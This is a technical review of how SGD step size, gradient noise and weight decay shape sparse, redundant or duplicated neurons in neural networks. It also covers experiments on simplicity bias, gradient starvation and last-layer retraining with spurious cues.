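Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few randomly chosen training examples, then changes the weights by that estimate times a step size called the learning rate. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute sparse features to the combination of large steps and random sampling. The large steps keep the training loss from falling, and meanwhile the noise in the gradient shrinks whatever the network doesn't need to fit the data.

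They first show that this noise is equivalent to errors in the labels. With squared-error loss and one example per step, an SGD step equals a step on the full training set with a random number added to every label. These numbers average zero, and with $n$ examples and a training loss of $L$, their mean square is $2(n-1)L$, so the noise fades as the network fits the data.

Large steps can stop the loss from falling. Suppose a model with a single weight $\theta$ predicts $\theta^2$, and the right answer is 1. With a step size of 1.2, gradient descent replaces $\theta$ with $\theta + 1.2\,\theta(1-\theta^2)$. Starting from 0.8, the weight goes to 1.15, 0.72, 1.13 and 0.74, and ends up alternating between about 0.73 and 1.14. With a step size below 1, it would settle at 1. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that this bouncing also occurs with random inputs, for a certain range of step sizes.

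The effect of the noise is easiest to follow in a diagonal linear network, which gives each input $x_j$ its own pair of weights, $u_j$ and $v_j$, and predicts $\sum_j u_j v_j x_j$. The gradient for $u_j$ is proportional to $v_j$, and the gradient for $v_j$ is proportional to $u_j$. Label noise therefore changes $u_j$ by $\varepsilon v_j$ and $v_j$ by $\varepsilon u_j$, where $\varepsilon$ is random with mean zero. This multiplies the sum $u_j+v_j$ by $1+\varepsilon$ and the difference $u_j-v_j$ by $1-\varepsilon$.

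Repeated random multiplications of this kind shrink a number. A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of it, and 500 such pairs leave less than 1%. The product $u_jv_j$, which is the effective weight on the input, shrinks along with the sum and the difference. The ordinary gradient restores the weight if the input matters for the prediction; otherwise the weight decays toward zero.

Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion (2022), in *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation*, proved a version of this in continuous time. The Lasso is a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero by penalising their absolute size. In their model, label noise has the same effect without an explicit penalty. Under conditions that make the sparsest solution recoverable, the unneeded weights shrink exponentially, while the needed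 weights keep fluctuating around their correct values by an amount proportional to the square root of the step size times the loss level. Reducing the step size at the end removes the fluctuation.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on their toy model with 200 inputs, 20 of them relevant. With only 80 training examples, many settings of the weights fitted the data perfectly. They used large steps for the first 10%, 30% or 50% of training. Longer periods of large steps gave lower test loss, and the predictor became sparser during these periods. Small steps did not have this effect, and large steps without random sampling did not in general lead to the sparsest solution.

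### From the toy model to deep networks

The proof of sparsity covers only the diagonal network. For other networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that, while the loss is stuck, SGD with large steps behaves like gradient descent with label noise of constant strength. They also conjecture that this noise shrinks the gradient of the network's output with respect to each weight, as measured by its total size over the training set, as far as fitting the data allows.

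In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, the gradient with respect to a neuron's outgoing weight is the neuron's activation. Shrinking this gradient makes the neuron active for fewer training examples, while fitting the data tends to align neurons that are active for similar examples. The conjecture therefore predicts both inactive and duplicated neurons.

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, had already proved a related result for the end of training. It applies to networks of any width and depth with smooth activation functions and squared-error loss, if training adds fresh random noise to the labels at every step. Consider all settings of the weights that give zero training error. Such a setting is stable under the noise exactly when it is a local minimum, among those settings,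 of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\nabla_\theta h(x_i,\theta)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $h$ is the network's output. In one experiment, they trained a model to recover a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. The training error soon reached zero with or without label noise. Without it, the test error stayed high, but with it, the test error also fell to zero, though much more slowly.

Blanc and colleagues' most relevant theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of tanh neurons and a single training example. At any stable solution, each hidden neuron is either inactive, with an outgoing weight of zero, or has one of two patterns. The two patterns have opposite signs in both the activation and the outgoing weight, so every active neuron contributes the same amount to the output. The theorem doesn't fix how many neurons are active, so a solution can be sparse and still contain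 many duplicates. They think the result probably extends to $k$ training examples, with the number of distinct patterns growing in proportion to $k$, but they did not prove it.

Ordinary training adds no noise to the labels, and the sampling noise vanishes as the loss approaches zero. In the account of Andriushchenko and colleagues, the stuck loss matters because it keeps the sampling noise strong long enough to have an effect.

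### Measurements on deep networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues trained DenseNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet without weight decay, so that any sparsity came from the step size and the noise. Near the end of the network, the share of distinct active neurons was typically 50–60% with small steps and 10–20% with large ones. This share fell steadily until they reduced the step size. On CIFAR-100, without momentum or data augmentation, the test error was about 60% with small steps and 35% with large ones.

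These results do not show whether the sparsity caused the better accuracy. With small steps, the early and middle layers also stayed very close to their random starting values, so those networks had hardly learned any features there. The comparison is therefore partly between networks that learned features and networks that did not.

Because this measure counts highly correlated neurons as one, it can't distinguish silent neurons from duplicated ones. Suppose 50 of a layer's 100 neurons are active for each input. If all 50 behave differently, the measure is 50%. If they form ten groups of five that rise and fall together, it is 10%, even though 50 neurons are still active. A drop from 50–60% to 10–20% could come from neurons falling silent, becoming copies of one another, or both.

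Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, extended these tests to more architectures and to ImageNet. They mostly trained each network at a constant learning rate, with no explicit penalty on the weights, until it classified all training examples correctly. At higher rates, a few neurons could approximate the network's features well, and the classes were more clearly separated relative to the variation within them. The learning rate also affected which cues the networks used.

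Barsbey and colleagues also removed between 10% and 90% of the neurons or filters from trained networks. Networks trained at higher learning rates kept more of their accuracy. Adjusting the learning rate combined compressibility with accuracy under changed conditions at least as well as adjusting other settings, including batch size, momentum and explicit penalties on the weights. However, tolerance to removal, like the share of distinct neurons, could reflect either silent neurons or spare copies, since a network can do without both.

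*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) reports that in wide three-layer networks trained at the best learning rate, activations had become markedly sparser after 10 training steps. The paper interprets this as a way that training stabilises itself when the steps are large.

### Two penalties, two outcomes

Weight decay can also produce sparse features, depending on which weights it penalises. Suppose two features carry the same signal, but the second is only 0.9 times as strong. A linear classifier with output weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ must satisfy $w_1+0.9\,w_2=1$ to fit the data.

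If the penalty applies only to the output weights, it is $w_1^2+w_2^2$. The cheapest solution is proportional to the strengths of the features:

$$w_1=\frac{1}{1+0.9^2}\approx0.55,\qquad w_2=\frac{0.9}{1+0.9^2}\approx0.50 .$$

The classifier uses both features, at a penalty of 0.55. Using only the first would cost 1.

Now suppose that each weight is a product, $w_j=a_jb_j$, and that weight decay penalises both factors. In a network, $a_j$ could be the size of a neuron's incoming weights and $b_j$ its outgoing weight. For a given product, $a_j^2+b_j^2$ is smallest when the factors are equal in size, and it then equals $2|w_j|$. The squared penalty on the factors therefore acts as an absolute-value penalty on the product:

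| Solution | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Penalty on output weights only | Penalty on both factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Both features | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 2.10 |
| Second feature only | 0 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 2.22 |

With the penalty on both factors, the best solution puts all the weight on the first feature. Replacing one unit of that weight takes 1.11 units on the second feature, so splitting the weight always increases the penalty. If the two features were exact copies, every split with positive weights that sum to 1 would have a penalty of 2, so weight decay would not determine the split.

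*Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2022) uses the same equivalence for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight leaves its contribution unchanged, so the weight of each neuron's contribution behaves like the product above.

The absolute-value penalty applies only to features with separate factors. If both signals are inputs to the same neuron, its incoming weights carry a squared penalty, and the solution with the smallest penalty again uses both signals in the ratio 1 to 0.9. So the same weight decay can spread weight over several inputs to one neuron while concentrating it on a few neurons. In a deep network, two features may also share their early layers, and then neither the squared nor the absolute-value form gives the penalty exactly.

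*Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) writes every weight as a product of several factors. Using more factors strengthens the preference for sparse solutions, but training does not always reach them. In a small fully connected network with four factors per weight, a large learning rate gave a model in which 99.4% of the weights were zero. A learning rate that was too small gave a model that was not sparse but generalised equally well, so sparsity is not always necessary for good generalisation.

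### How weight decay merges neurons

Condensation is the gathering of neurons into groups with similar outputs. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) explains that ReLU neurons whose incoming weights point in the same direction are effectively one neuron. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied how weight decay causes condensation in a network with one hidden layer and a single number as input.

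Each neuron in their network has a direction, set by its incoming weight and offset, and an amplitude, which is the size of its incoming weights times that of its outgoing weight. Let $q$ be the average, over the training set, of the prediction error times the output that a neuron in that direction would have if its incoming weights had length one. For a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are equal in size, and whose outgoing weight is positive, the amplitude $A$ changes as

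$$\frac{dA}{dt}=-2A\,(\lambda+2q),$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. The amplitude is steady only if $q=-\lambda/2$. If $q$ is closer to zero, the neuron's contribution to the fit is too small to offset weight decay, and the neuron shrinks. Meanwhile its direction turns toward a nearby minimum of $q$. For a given set of prediction errors and $n$ training examples, there are at most $4n$ directions where $q$ has a minimum or maximum, so many neurons gather around a few directions.

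This can continue after the network has fitted the data because weight decay keeps a small error in its predictions. As the weights shrink, this error grows and the pull on the neurons' directions becomes stronger.

In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a network of 200 neurons to fit four points from a function made of two ReLU pieces. The training loss reached its minimum at epoch 447, when the neurons still pointed in many directions. Their amplitudes levelled off around epoch 16,000. By epoch 80,000 the neurons had formed tight groups, and the learned function was close to the target. In experiments with other targets, the network ended with more directions than the target had.

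The theorems cover parts of this sequence under separate assumptions. The theorem on the final stage assumes that a group of neurons already lies near a slowly moving minimum of $q$, and proves that the angles between those neurons then shrink exponentially. Xu and colleagues also saw weight vectors align in a transformer trained with weight decay, but they have no theory for that case.

Their equation also shows how fast the weaker feature in the two-penalty example would disappear. If the first neuron is steady at $q=-\lambda/2$, a neuron with 0.9 times the signal has $q=-0.45\lambda$, so its amplitude falls at a rate of $0.2\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.0005$ and plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1, losing 63% of the amplitude would take 100,000 steps. With 128 images per step, that is 256 epochs on CIFAR-10. The exact number means little because this calculation applies a regression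 model to a classifier, but a slightly weaker duplicate could plausibly survive a training run of ordinary length.

### When sparse features hurt

Petrini and colleagues found that sparse features can make generalisation worse. They compared two ways of training fully connected networks. In lazy training, the starting weights are so large that the hidden neurons barely change, and the network mainly learns how to combine them. In feature learning, the neurons adapt to the data, and small starting weights or weight decay make the result sparse. The number of distinct neurons such a network uses is at most proportional to the number of training examples, however wide the network is.

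They calculated how quickly the test error falls with the number of training examples $n$ when the network has to learn a smooth random function on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. If the function is smooth enough, the error falls in proportion to

$$n^{-2d/(d-1)}\ \text{with lazy training, and}\quad n^{-(d+2)/(d-1)}\ \text{with feature learning.}$$

In five dimensions the exponents are −2.5 for lazy training and −1.75 for feature learning. Ten times as much data would therefore divide the error by about 316 with lazy training but only by about 56 with feature learning. Petrini and colleagues derived these rates with asymptotic arguments that are not fully rigorous, but their numerical tests agreed with the predicted rates.

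A ReLU neuron adds a kink to the network's output where it switches on. A few neurons can fit all the training examples, but their kinks make the predictions uneven between those examples. Many neurons with evenly spread directions would give smoother predictions. The extra neurons would therefore improve predictions on new data, even though they are redundant on the training set.

Fully connected networks also had lower test error with lazy training than with feature learning on three standard image datasets. Their predictions changed less, too, when Petrini and colleagues slightly warped the images, moving each pixel by about one position on average. Modern convolutional networks, however, do better when they learn features. Sparse features also help fully connected networks when the answer doesn't depend on part of the input, such as the pixels in the corners of an image. So whether sparsity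 helps depends on the task and the architecture.

Large steps can also produce a harmful kind of sparsity. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) describes networks with one hidden layer, trained on noisy data with large steps and without random sampling or weight decay. Each neuron ended up active for only a tiny fraction of the data but kept large weights, an effect the paper calls neural shattering. Such a network is sparse for every input, but it consists of many local adjustments rather than a few features shared by many examples. The paper also found that additional data helped less as the number of input dimensions grew, which is the curse of dimensionality in its title.

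### Removing neurons from a wide layer

Doimo and colleagues looked for duplicated neurons by setting the activations of most last-layer neurons in a trained network to zero, leaving only a random subset unchanged. They then measured the accuracy without retraining, and repeated this for 500 random subsets of each size. This is a stricter test than a linear probe, because the classifier can't adjust its weights to make up for the missing neurons.

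Small subsets of neurons performed badly, but adding neurons improved accuracy quickly. Above a critical size, the subsets did about as well as complete networks whose last layer had the same number of neurons. As the subsets grew further, their test error approached that of an ensemble of 20 wide networks. The gap shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of neurons, as one would expect from averaging independent measurements of the same quantity.

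Subsets above the critical size had three properties:

- They classified almost all training examples correctly.
- A linear formula could reconstruct the activations of the whole layer from the subset almost perfectly.
- The small errors of this reconstruction were almost uncorrelated between neurons, as independent noise would be.

Doimo and colleagues call such a subset a clone. The critical sizes were far smaller than the layers:

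| Task | Neurons in the layer | Critical size of a subset | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digits (MNIST) | 512 | about 50 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | about 100 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | about 200 | 14 |

The intrinsic dimension is an estimate of how many coordinates are needed to describe the features. Doimo's doctoral thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), relates the redundancy to the features' low intrinsic dimension, since a layer with far more neurons than coordinates can encode each coordinate many times.

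Because the subsets are random, the result means that almost any 100 neurons are enough. It doesn't imply that the layer consists of five fixed, identical groups of 100. Single neurons may all differ from one another, as long as each large enough sample contains the same information.

The duplication developed in two stages in a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Until about epoch 160, the reconstruction errors became less correlated. The full network then reached zero training error, but its subsets did not. Over the next 20 epochs, subsets of 128 and 256 neurons also reached zero training error, and the test error improved slightly. The second stage therefore falls in the terminal phase of training, when Papyan and colleagues observed neural collapse.

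Weight decay and fitting the training set were both necessary. Without weight decay, the reconstruction errors stayed correlated throughout training and the gap in test error did not follow the square-root rule. A ResNet50 with 8,192 last-layer neurons still misclassified about 8% of the training images on ImageNet, and even random subsets of 4,096 neurons could not reproduce the whole layer. Weight decay was also about twelve times weaker in that network than in the CIFAR-10 one, so the training errors may not be the only reason the subsets failed.

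Test error hardly changed when Doimo and colleagues widened only the last layer of a narrow ResNet. But when they widened the rest of a DenseNet and kept its last layer at 128 neurons, redundancy still appeared, and 16 random neurons were enough to fit the training set. They conclude that redundancy depends on the capacity of the whole network.

*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) reports that in pretrained networks, sufficiently large random subsets of neurons from the same layer closely resemble each other and perform about equally well on many new tasks. This redundancy is compatible with the ImageNet result, because a subset can be good enough for a new task without reproducing everything in the layer.

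### Few features in many neurons

Neural collapse makes redundancy unavoidable in a wide layer. A ten-class simplex has only nine dimensions, so in a fully collapsed layer of 512 neurons, nine suitably chosen neurons would determine the activations of the other 503, apart from constant offsets. The network can therefore have many duplicated neurons even when it has few distinct features.

Collapse doesn't determine how the repetition is distributed across neurons. On CIFAR-10, the information must be spread over much of the layer, because random subsets of about 100 neurons succeed. Under collapse, nine neurons could instead carry all the information while the other 503 were inactive. A random subset of 100 would then contain all nine with a probability of only about three in ten million, so almost every subset would fail.

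The two-penalty example explains why weight decay allows this. It removes a weaker duplicate but has no preference between exact copies. If the copies contain independent noise, using several of them is better, because averaging reduces the noise at no extra penalty. The same can hold for a weaker feature. Suppose both features in the example have independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the absolute-value penalty costs $p$ per unit of weight. The total cost is

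$$\sigma^2\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)+p\,\big(|w_1|+|w_2|\big),\qquad w_1+0.9\,w_2=1 .$$

If all the weight starts on the first feature, moving a small amount $\varepsilon$ onto the second raises the penalty by $0.1\,p\,\varepsilon$ and lowers the noise term by about $1.8\,\sigma^2\varepsilon$. The second feature is therefore worth using whenever $p$ is less than $18\sigma^2$. When weight decay is light, a fairly small amount of independent noise makes a weaker copy worth keeping.

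According to *Stochastic Collapse* (2023), the noise from random sampling in SGD can also draw large networks toward simpler subnetworks in which some neurons have vanished or become redundant. Two neurons with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. A ReLU neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero receives no gradient, so it stays at zero. Noise can push a network into either state, but SGD cannot then move it out.

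Whole layers can also be redundant. In *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026) tracked how tightly each layer of an image classifier clustered examples of the same class. Once the pattern stabilised, they removed the late layers that mainly reduced variation within classes, put a small classifier in their place and continued training. This removed 35% to 94% of the parameters across 21 combinations of network and dataset. When the replacement was a linear classifier, accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the full networks.

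The duplication that Doimo and colleagues found is therefore compatible with the view that a network keeps few distinct features. They suggest that beyond a certain width, additional neurons copy existing features instead of fitting new ones. But removing neurons can't show which cues those features depend on.

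## Experiments with two cues for the same label

Researchers can find out which cues a network depends on by training it on a dataset built so that two known properties of each input both predict the label. They then test the network on inputs where the two properties predict different labels.

A network can represent a cue without using it. It represents a cue if a probe can recover the cue from its features, and uses it if changing the cue changes its predictions. Suppose the only neuron in the last hidden layer that responds to headlights has output weights of zero. Hiding the headlights wouldn't change the network's predictions, but a linear probe trained on photographs where wheels and headlights vary independently could still detect headlights from that layer's features.

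### Colour, shape and texture

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures, and trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. In some training sets, shape and colour matched perfectly, so that, for example, every triangle was red and every trapezoid orange, and either property was enough to determine the label. In others, shape matched texture. They then used linear probes to test how well each property could still be read from the networks' upper layers.

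When two cues predicted the same label, both networks represented colour much better than shape, and shape much better than texture. Before training, colour was already the easiest of the three to recover with a probe and texture the hardest, so the random starting features favoured the same cues. In some layers of AlexNet, the less favoured cue was harder to recover after training than before, although it predicted the label perfectly. Hermann and Lampinen found that suppressed properties often remained partly recoverable.

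Networks can also rely on an easier cue when it is less reliable. In another experiment, the inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each string contained an easy cue that a single linear layer could extract. The other half contained a hard cue based on XOR, which depends on a combination of bits and has no linear relation to any one of them. The hard cue agreed with the label 90% of the time, but small networks relied more on the easy cue when it agreed only 80% of the time. They learned the hard cue from the same number of examples when the easy cue predicted the label poorly.

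Probes recovered the hard cue reliably only from networks that used it, and non-linear probes did little better. So in this case the unused cue was missing from the representation as well as from the predictions. Probes could still recover single input bits with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept much of the input but had not computed the combination of bits that formed the cue.

Hermann and Lampinen compared separately trained networks by which images each represented as similar. Networks were more alike when they classified an easier property. The correlation was 0.62 between two networks that classified shape and 0.41 between two that classified texture, which is harder. Two untrained networks also had a correlation of 0.62, so part of the similarity may come from the architecture.

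### Networks that use only the simplest cue

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested which cues trained networks use. They measured a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify the data using that cue alone. A linear cue is positive for one class and negative for the other, so it needs one piece. A five-slab cue places the classes in five alternating bands, so it needs four.

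One dataset had a linear cue and 49 five-slab cues, and any one of the 50 was enough to determine the label. To test whether a trained network relied on a cue, the researchers replaced the cue's value in each test example with its value in a randomly chosen example. They then scored how well the network ranked the two classes, from 0.5 for chance to 1 for a perfect ranking. Replacing the linear cue lowered the score to 0.5. Replacing all 49 other cues at once left it at 1 and hardly changed the network's outputs. Networks trained without the linear cue learned the other cues perfectly, so neither the size of the training set nor the architecture had prevented networks from learning them when the linear cue was present.

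In a second dataset, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with 0 always above a car and 1 always above a truck. Four modern architectures trained on these images scored between 0.50 and 0.54 when the digits were replaced and 1.00 when the photographs were replaced, so they also relied almost entirely on one cue, the digit. A network trained on the photographs alone could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

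Shah and colleagues call this preference extreme simplicity bias. It persisted when they changed the optimiser, activation function, weight decay or dropout, and when the simple cue was less reliable. With a linear cue that allowed at most 95% accuracy and seven-slab cues that allowed 100%, networks reached about 95% on new data and fell to 50% when the linear cue was replaced. A search over 180 combinations of training settings did not change this. However, networks that started from weights that already used a slab cue retained some dependence on it.

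Their theorem covers a network with one hidden layer, whose inputs are a linear cue, a three-slab cue and many inputs of pure noise. After a bounded number of training steps, the weights on the linear cue are roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times those on the three-slab cue, where $d$ is the total number of inputs. The weights on the three-slab cue stay close to their random starting values. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later defined simplicity bias more generally and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

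These tests could not detect a slab cue that a network represented but did not use. The theorem gives more direct evidence about representation because it describes the hidden layer, where the three-slab cue has almost no weight.

### Ensembles of networks with planted cues

If separately trained networks used different cues, averaging their predictions could make up for what each one ignored. Shah and colleagues tested this on two datasets, using training sets small enough that single networks reached only about 75% accuracy on new data.

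In the first dataset, all the cues were five-slab cues and equally simple. Networks with different random starting points used different cues. Averaging five networks in an ensemble gained about 15 percentage points, and averaging ten gained about 20. Some of this gain may have come from averaging out the networks' individual overfitting, so the gain doesn't measure the benefit of different cues alone.

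The second dataset had one linear cue, which was uninformative in half of the examples, and many perfectly reliable seven-slab cues. A network that uses only the linear cue gets the informative half right and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is 75%. Every network did this, and they made their mistakes on the same examples. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks also had 75% accuracy.

Different random starting points therefore led networks to use different cues only when no cue was clearly easier than the others. The multi-view theory of ensembles depends on networks differing in this way. If one cue is much easier, every member of an ensemble may miss the same other cues, and adding members won't fix that.

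### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for the way that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. The logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, shows how this works. Let the label $y$ be $1$ or $-1$, and let the score be $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, with one term for each cue. The margin $m$ is $y$ times the score, so it is positive when the answer is correct. Then

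$$\ell=\log\big(1+e^{-m}\big),\qquad -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_2}=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\;y\,x_2 .$$

The fraction on the right is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. It depends on the total margin, regardless of which cue produced it. If a network has learned to recognise cars by their wheels with a margin of 5, the signal for learning the headlights is about 75 times weaker than at the start, so a change that would have taken 100 steps now takes about 7,500.

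This requires the model to learn one cue before the other. A linear classifier that receives both cues from the start learns them together, in proportion to their strength. But in a deep network, the hidden layers may take much longer to learn to compute one cue than the other.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally defined one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this occurs for two weakly coupled features of unequal strength, with two classes, cross-entropy loss and weight decay. The proof assumes lazy training, in which the hidden neurons barely change. It therefore explains why a network may make little use of a feature it already has, but does not show whether the hidden layers would develop that feature.

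Starvation is much weaker if the first cue sometimes fails. When the wheels indicate the wrong label with a margin of −5, the factor is 0.993, about 148 times its value at a margin of 5. If this happens in 1% of the training examples, they contribute about 1.5 times as much total gradient as the other 99%. A network can then lower its loss by learning the second cue or by memorising the exceptions.

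Pezeshki and colleagues proposed a remedy called spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared scores. The best margin is then the same finite number for every training example, so the network gains nothing by becoming ever more confident on examples it can already classify with the first cue.

The experiment tested spectral decoupling on coloured digits, where the task was to separate 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network that used only digit shape could reach at most 75% accuracy. On the test images, a network trained in the ordinary way scored 23.7%, one trained with spectral decoupling scored 68.4%, and one trained on grey digits scored 73.0%. The decoupled network had still learned colour. On coloured images without digits, it and the ordinary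 network both scored 9.4%, as they would by following colour, but the decoupled network was less confident. Its response to shape could therefore outweigh its response to colour. The experiment used the test data to choose the strength of the penalty, so the result shows that the balance between cues can be controlled, but not that the method would find the right balance on its own.

### Retraining only the last layer

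Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether networks that seem to ignore a cue still represent it. They froze a trained network's feature extractor and trained a new final layer on a small dataset in which the misleading cue no longer predicted the label.

They measured accuracy on the worst group, the combination of label and misleading cue on which the network does worst. On Waterbirds, a set of composite images in which water birds usually appear over water and land birds over land, retraining raised this accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair and the misleading cue was gender. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy on this task from 46.9% to 88.3%.

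The Waterbirds result is weak evidence of what the network learned from Waterbirds, because its training began with ImageNet weights. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network that had never been trained on Waterbirds and reached 88.2%. Networks trained on Waterbirds from random weights reached only 53.9% after last-layer retraining, close to chance for two classes. CelebA is better evidence of learning, since networks trained from scratch improved from 39.8% to 85.0%. But hair colour was not redundant in CelebA. Women without blond hair made up 44% of the images and blond women 14%, so a network that used gender alone would have misclassified a large share of the training set.

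Kirichenko and colleagues tested redundancy more closely, using images with two halves, similar to those of Shah and colleagues. The upper half shows a 0 or a 1, and the lower half shows one of two classes that are harder to tell apart and that determine the label. They trained small ResNets on these images from random starting weights, with the upper digit matching the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the images. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks scored 0% on images whose halves disagreed, because they followed the digit every time.

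They then trained a probe to recover the lower half. For comparison, they trained the same probe on a network whose training used only the upper digits and so did not favor learning about the lower images.

| Lower half | Network trained on upper digits only | Upper digit matches label in 100% of images | Upper digit matches label in 95% or 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 92.5% | 99% | above the comparison network |
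| Coat or dress | 92.1% | similar to the comparison network | above the comparison network |
| Car or truck | 61.4% | similar to the comparison network | above the comparison network |

The lower half is redundant in the sense used so far only when the digit predicts the label 100% of the time. At 95% or 99%, the lower half corrects the digit's errors, so the network needs it for the training task. In the fully redundant case, the experiments give clear evidence that the network learned the second cue only when that cue was another pair of digits. When the cue was cars and trucks, the probe found no more than general-purpose features would provide.

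This agrees with what Shah and colleagues found. Kirichenko and colleagues say their results do not contradict that work, but they dispute the broader conclusion that a network which ignores a cue has failed to learn it. In another of their experiments, colour determined the label of every training digit. The network's accuracy on the worst group was 0%, and retraining the last layer raised it to 77.3%. Some of that accuracy may not reflect learning about shape on this task, since digits are easy to classify even from features learned for another purpose.

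Retraining only the last layer also recovers less than training the whole network can. On images whose shape and texture suggested different objects, an ImageNet network followed the shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures increased this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%. The original features contained some information about shape, but a new linear layer using them could not match a network that had learned its features from the altered images.

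### Training choices that change use

Methods designed to counter misleading cues appear to help mainly by improving the last layer. Group DRO, for example, minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. On Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy of 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. Retraining the last layer changed these figures to 91.1% and 90.0%. Across their six datasets, no such method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once the last layers were retrained.

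Weight decay also had more effect on which features the networks used than on which they represented. On CelebA, networks trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy, about five points below the best setting, but the highest after their last layers were retrained. The one exception was a satellite-image dataset, where some weight decay seemed to improve the features. Training length had little effect on what retraining could recover, so these experiments give no sign that longer training steadily erases a useful cue.

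Retraining the last layer works better on held-out images than on the original training images, even when both sets are balanced between groups. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.3% with held-out images and 80.7% with training images. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) considers a possible link to neural collapse, because the features of held-out images have not collapsed and may retain variation that a new classifier can use. Ordinary overfitting to the training images would produce the same difference.

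### Supplying the shortcut as a simplex

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, tracked neural collapse in networks trained with misleading cues. In their version of CIFAR-10, each class usually appeared with its own type of image corruption, such as noise or blur, and only 5% of training images broke the pattern. The statistics for NC1 to NC3 fell quickly during the first 60 epochs, as the network learned the corruptions. They then levelled off, whereas on ordinary CIFAR-10 they all approached zero. The training loss on the exceptions eventually reached zero, but accuracy on test images that broke the pattern stayed low, which suggests that the network had memorised the exceptions.

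A stalled collapse can therefore indicate that a shortcut conflicts with some of the labels. Checking for one would not detect a shortcut that always agrees with the labels, because a classifier that detects only wheels can still collapse completely.

Wang and colleagues also used a simplex to steer training away from the shortcut. They assigned each type of corruption a fixed vector, with the vectors forming a simplex, and appended the matching vector to the network's learned features for every training image. The classifier could then identify the corruption from the appended vector alone. At test time, they replaced the vector with zeros.

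This uses gradient starvation to weaken the shortcut. Once the appended vector accounts for the images that follow the pattern, those images contribute little gradient, and the exceptions have more influence on the learned features. Accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 39.5% to 65.3% with 5% exceptions, and from 17.1% to 40.1% with 0.5%. Accuracy also improved on photographs of faces, dogs and cats, and human activities. Random vectors could also identify the corruption but worked much worse than a simplex, so the geometry of the vectors mattered as well as the information they carried.

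The method requires a label for the misleading cue in every training image. It can steer learning away from a known shortcut, but it does not find redundant cues on its own.

### Which cues win

A cue's predictivity and availability both influence whether a network uses it. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) defines predictivity as the share of examples in which the cue's sign matches the label. Availability is how easily a network can extract and use the cue, and it has no agreed formula. Hermann and Lampinen estimated it by probing untrained networks, while Shah and colleagues counted the pieces of a decision boundary. *Sometimes less is more* uses parity cues, which depend on whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and treats cues with longer groups as less available.

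Architecture and training also affect which cue a network relies on. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises experiments in which non-linear networks, especially deeper ones, relied on easily extracted cues more than their predictive power justified, while linear models showed no such bias. Large learning rates, which Barsbey and colleagues linked to compressible networks, also made networks rely less on misleading cues in tasks where only the intended cue was fully reliable.

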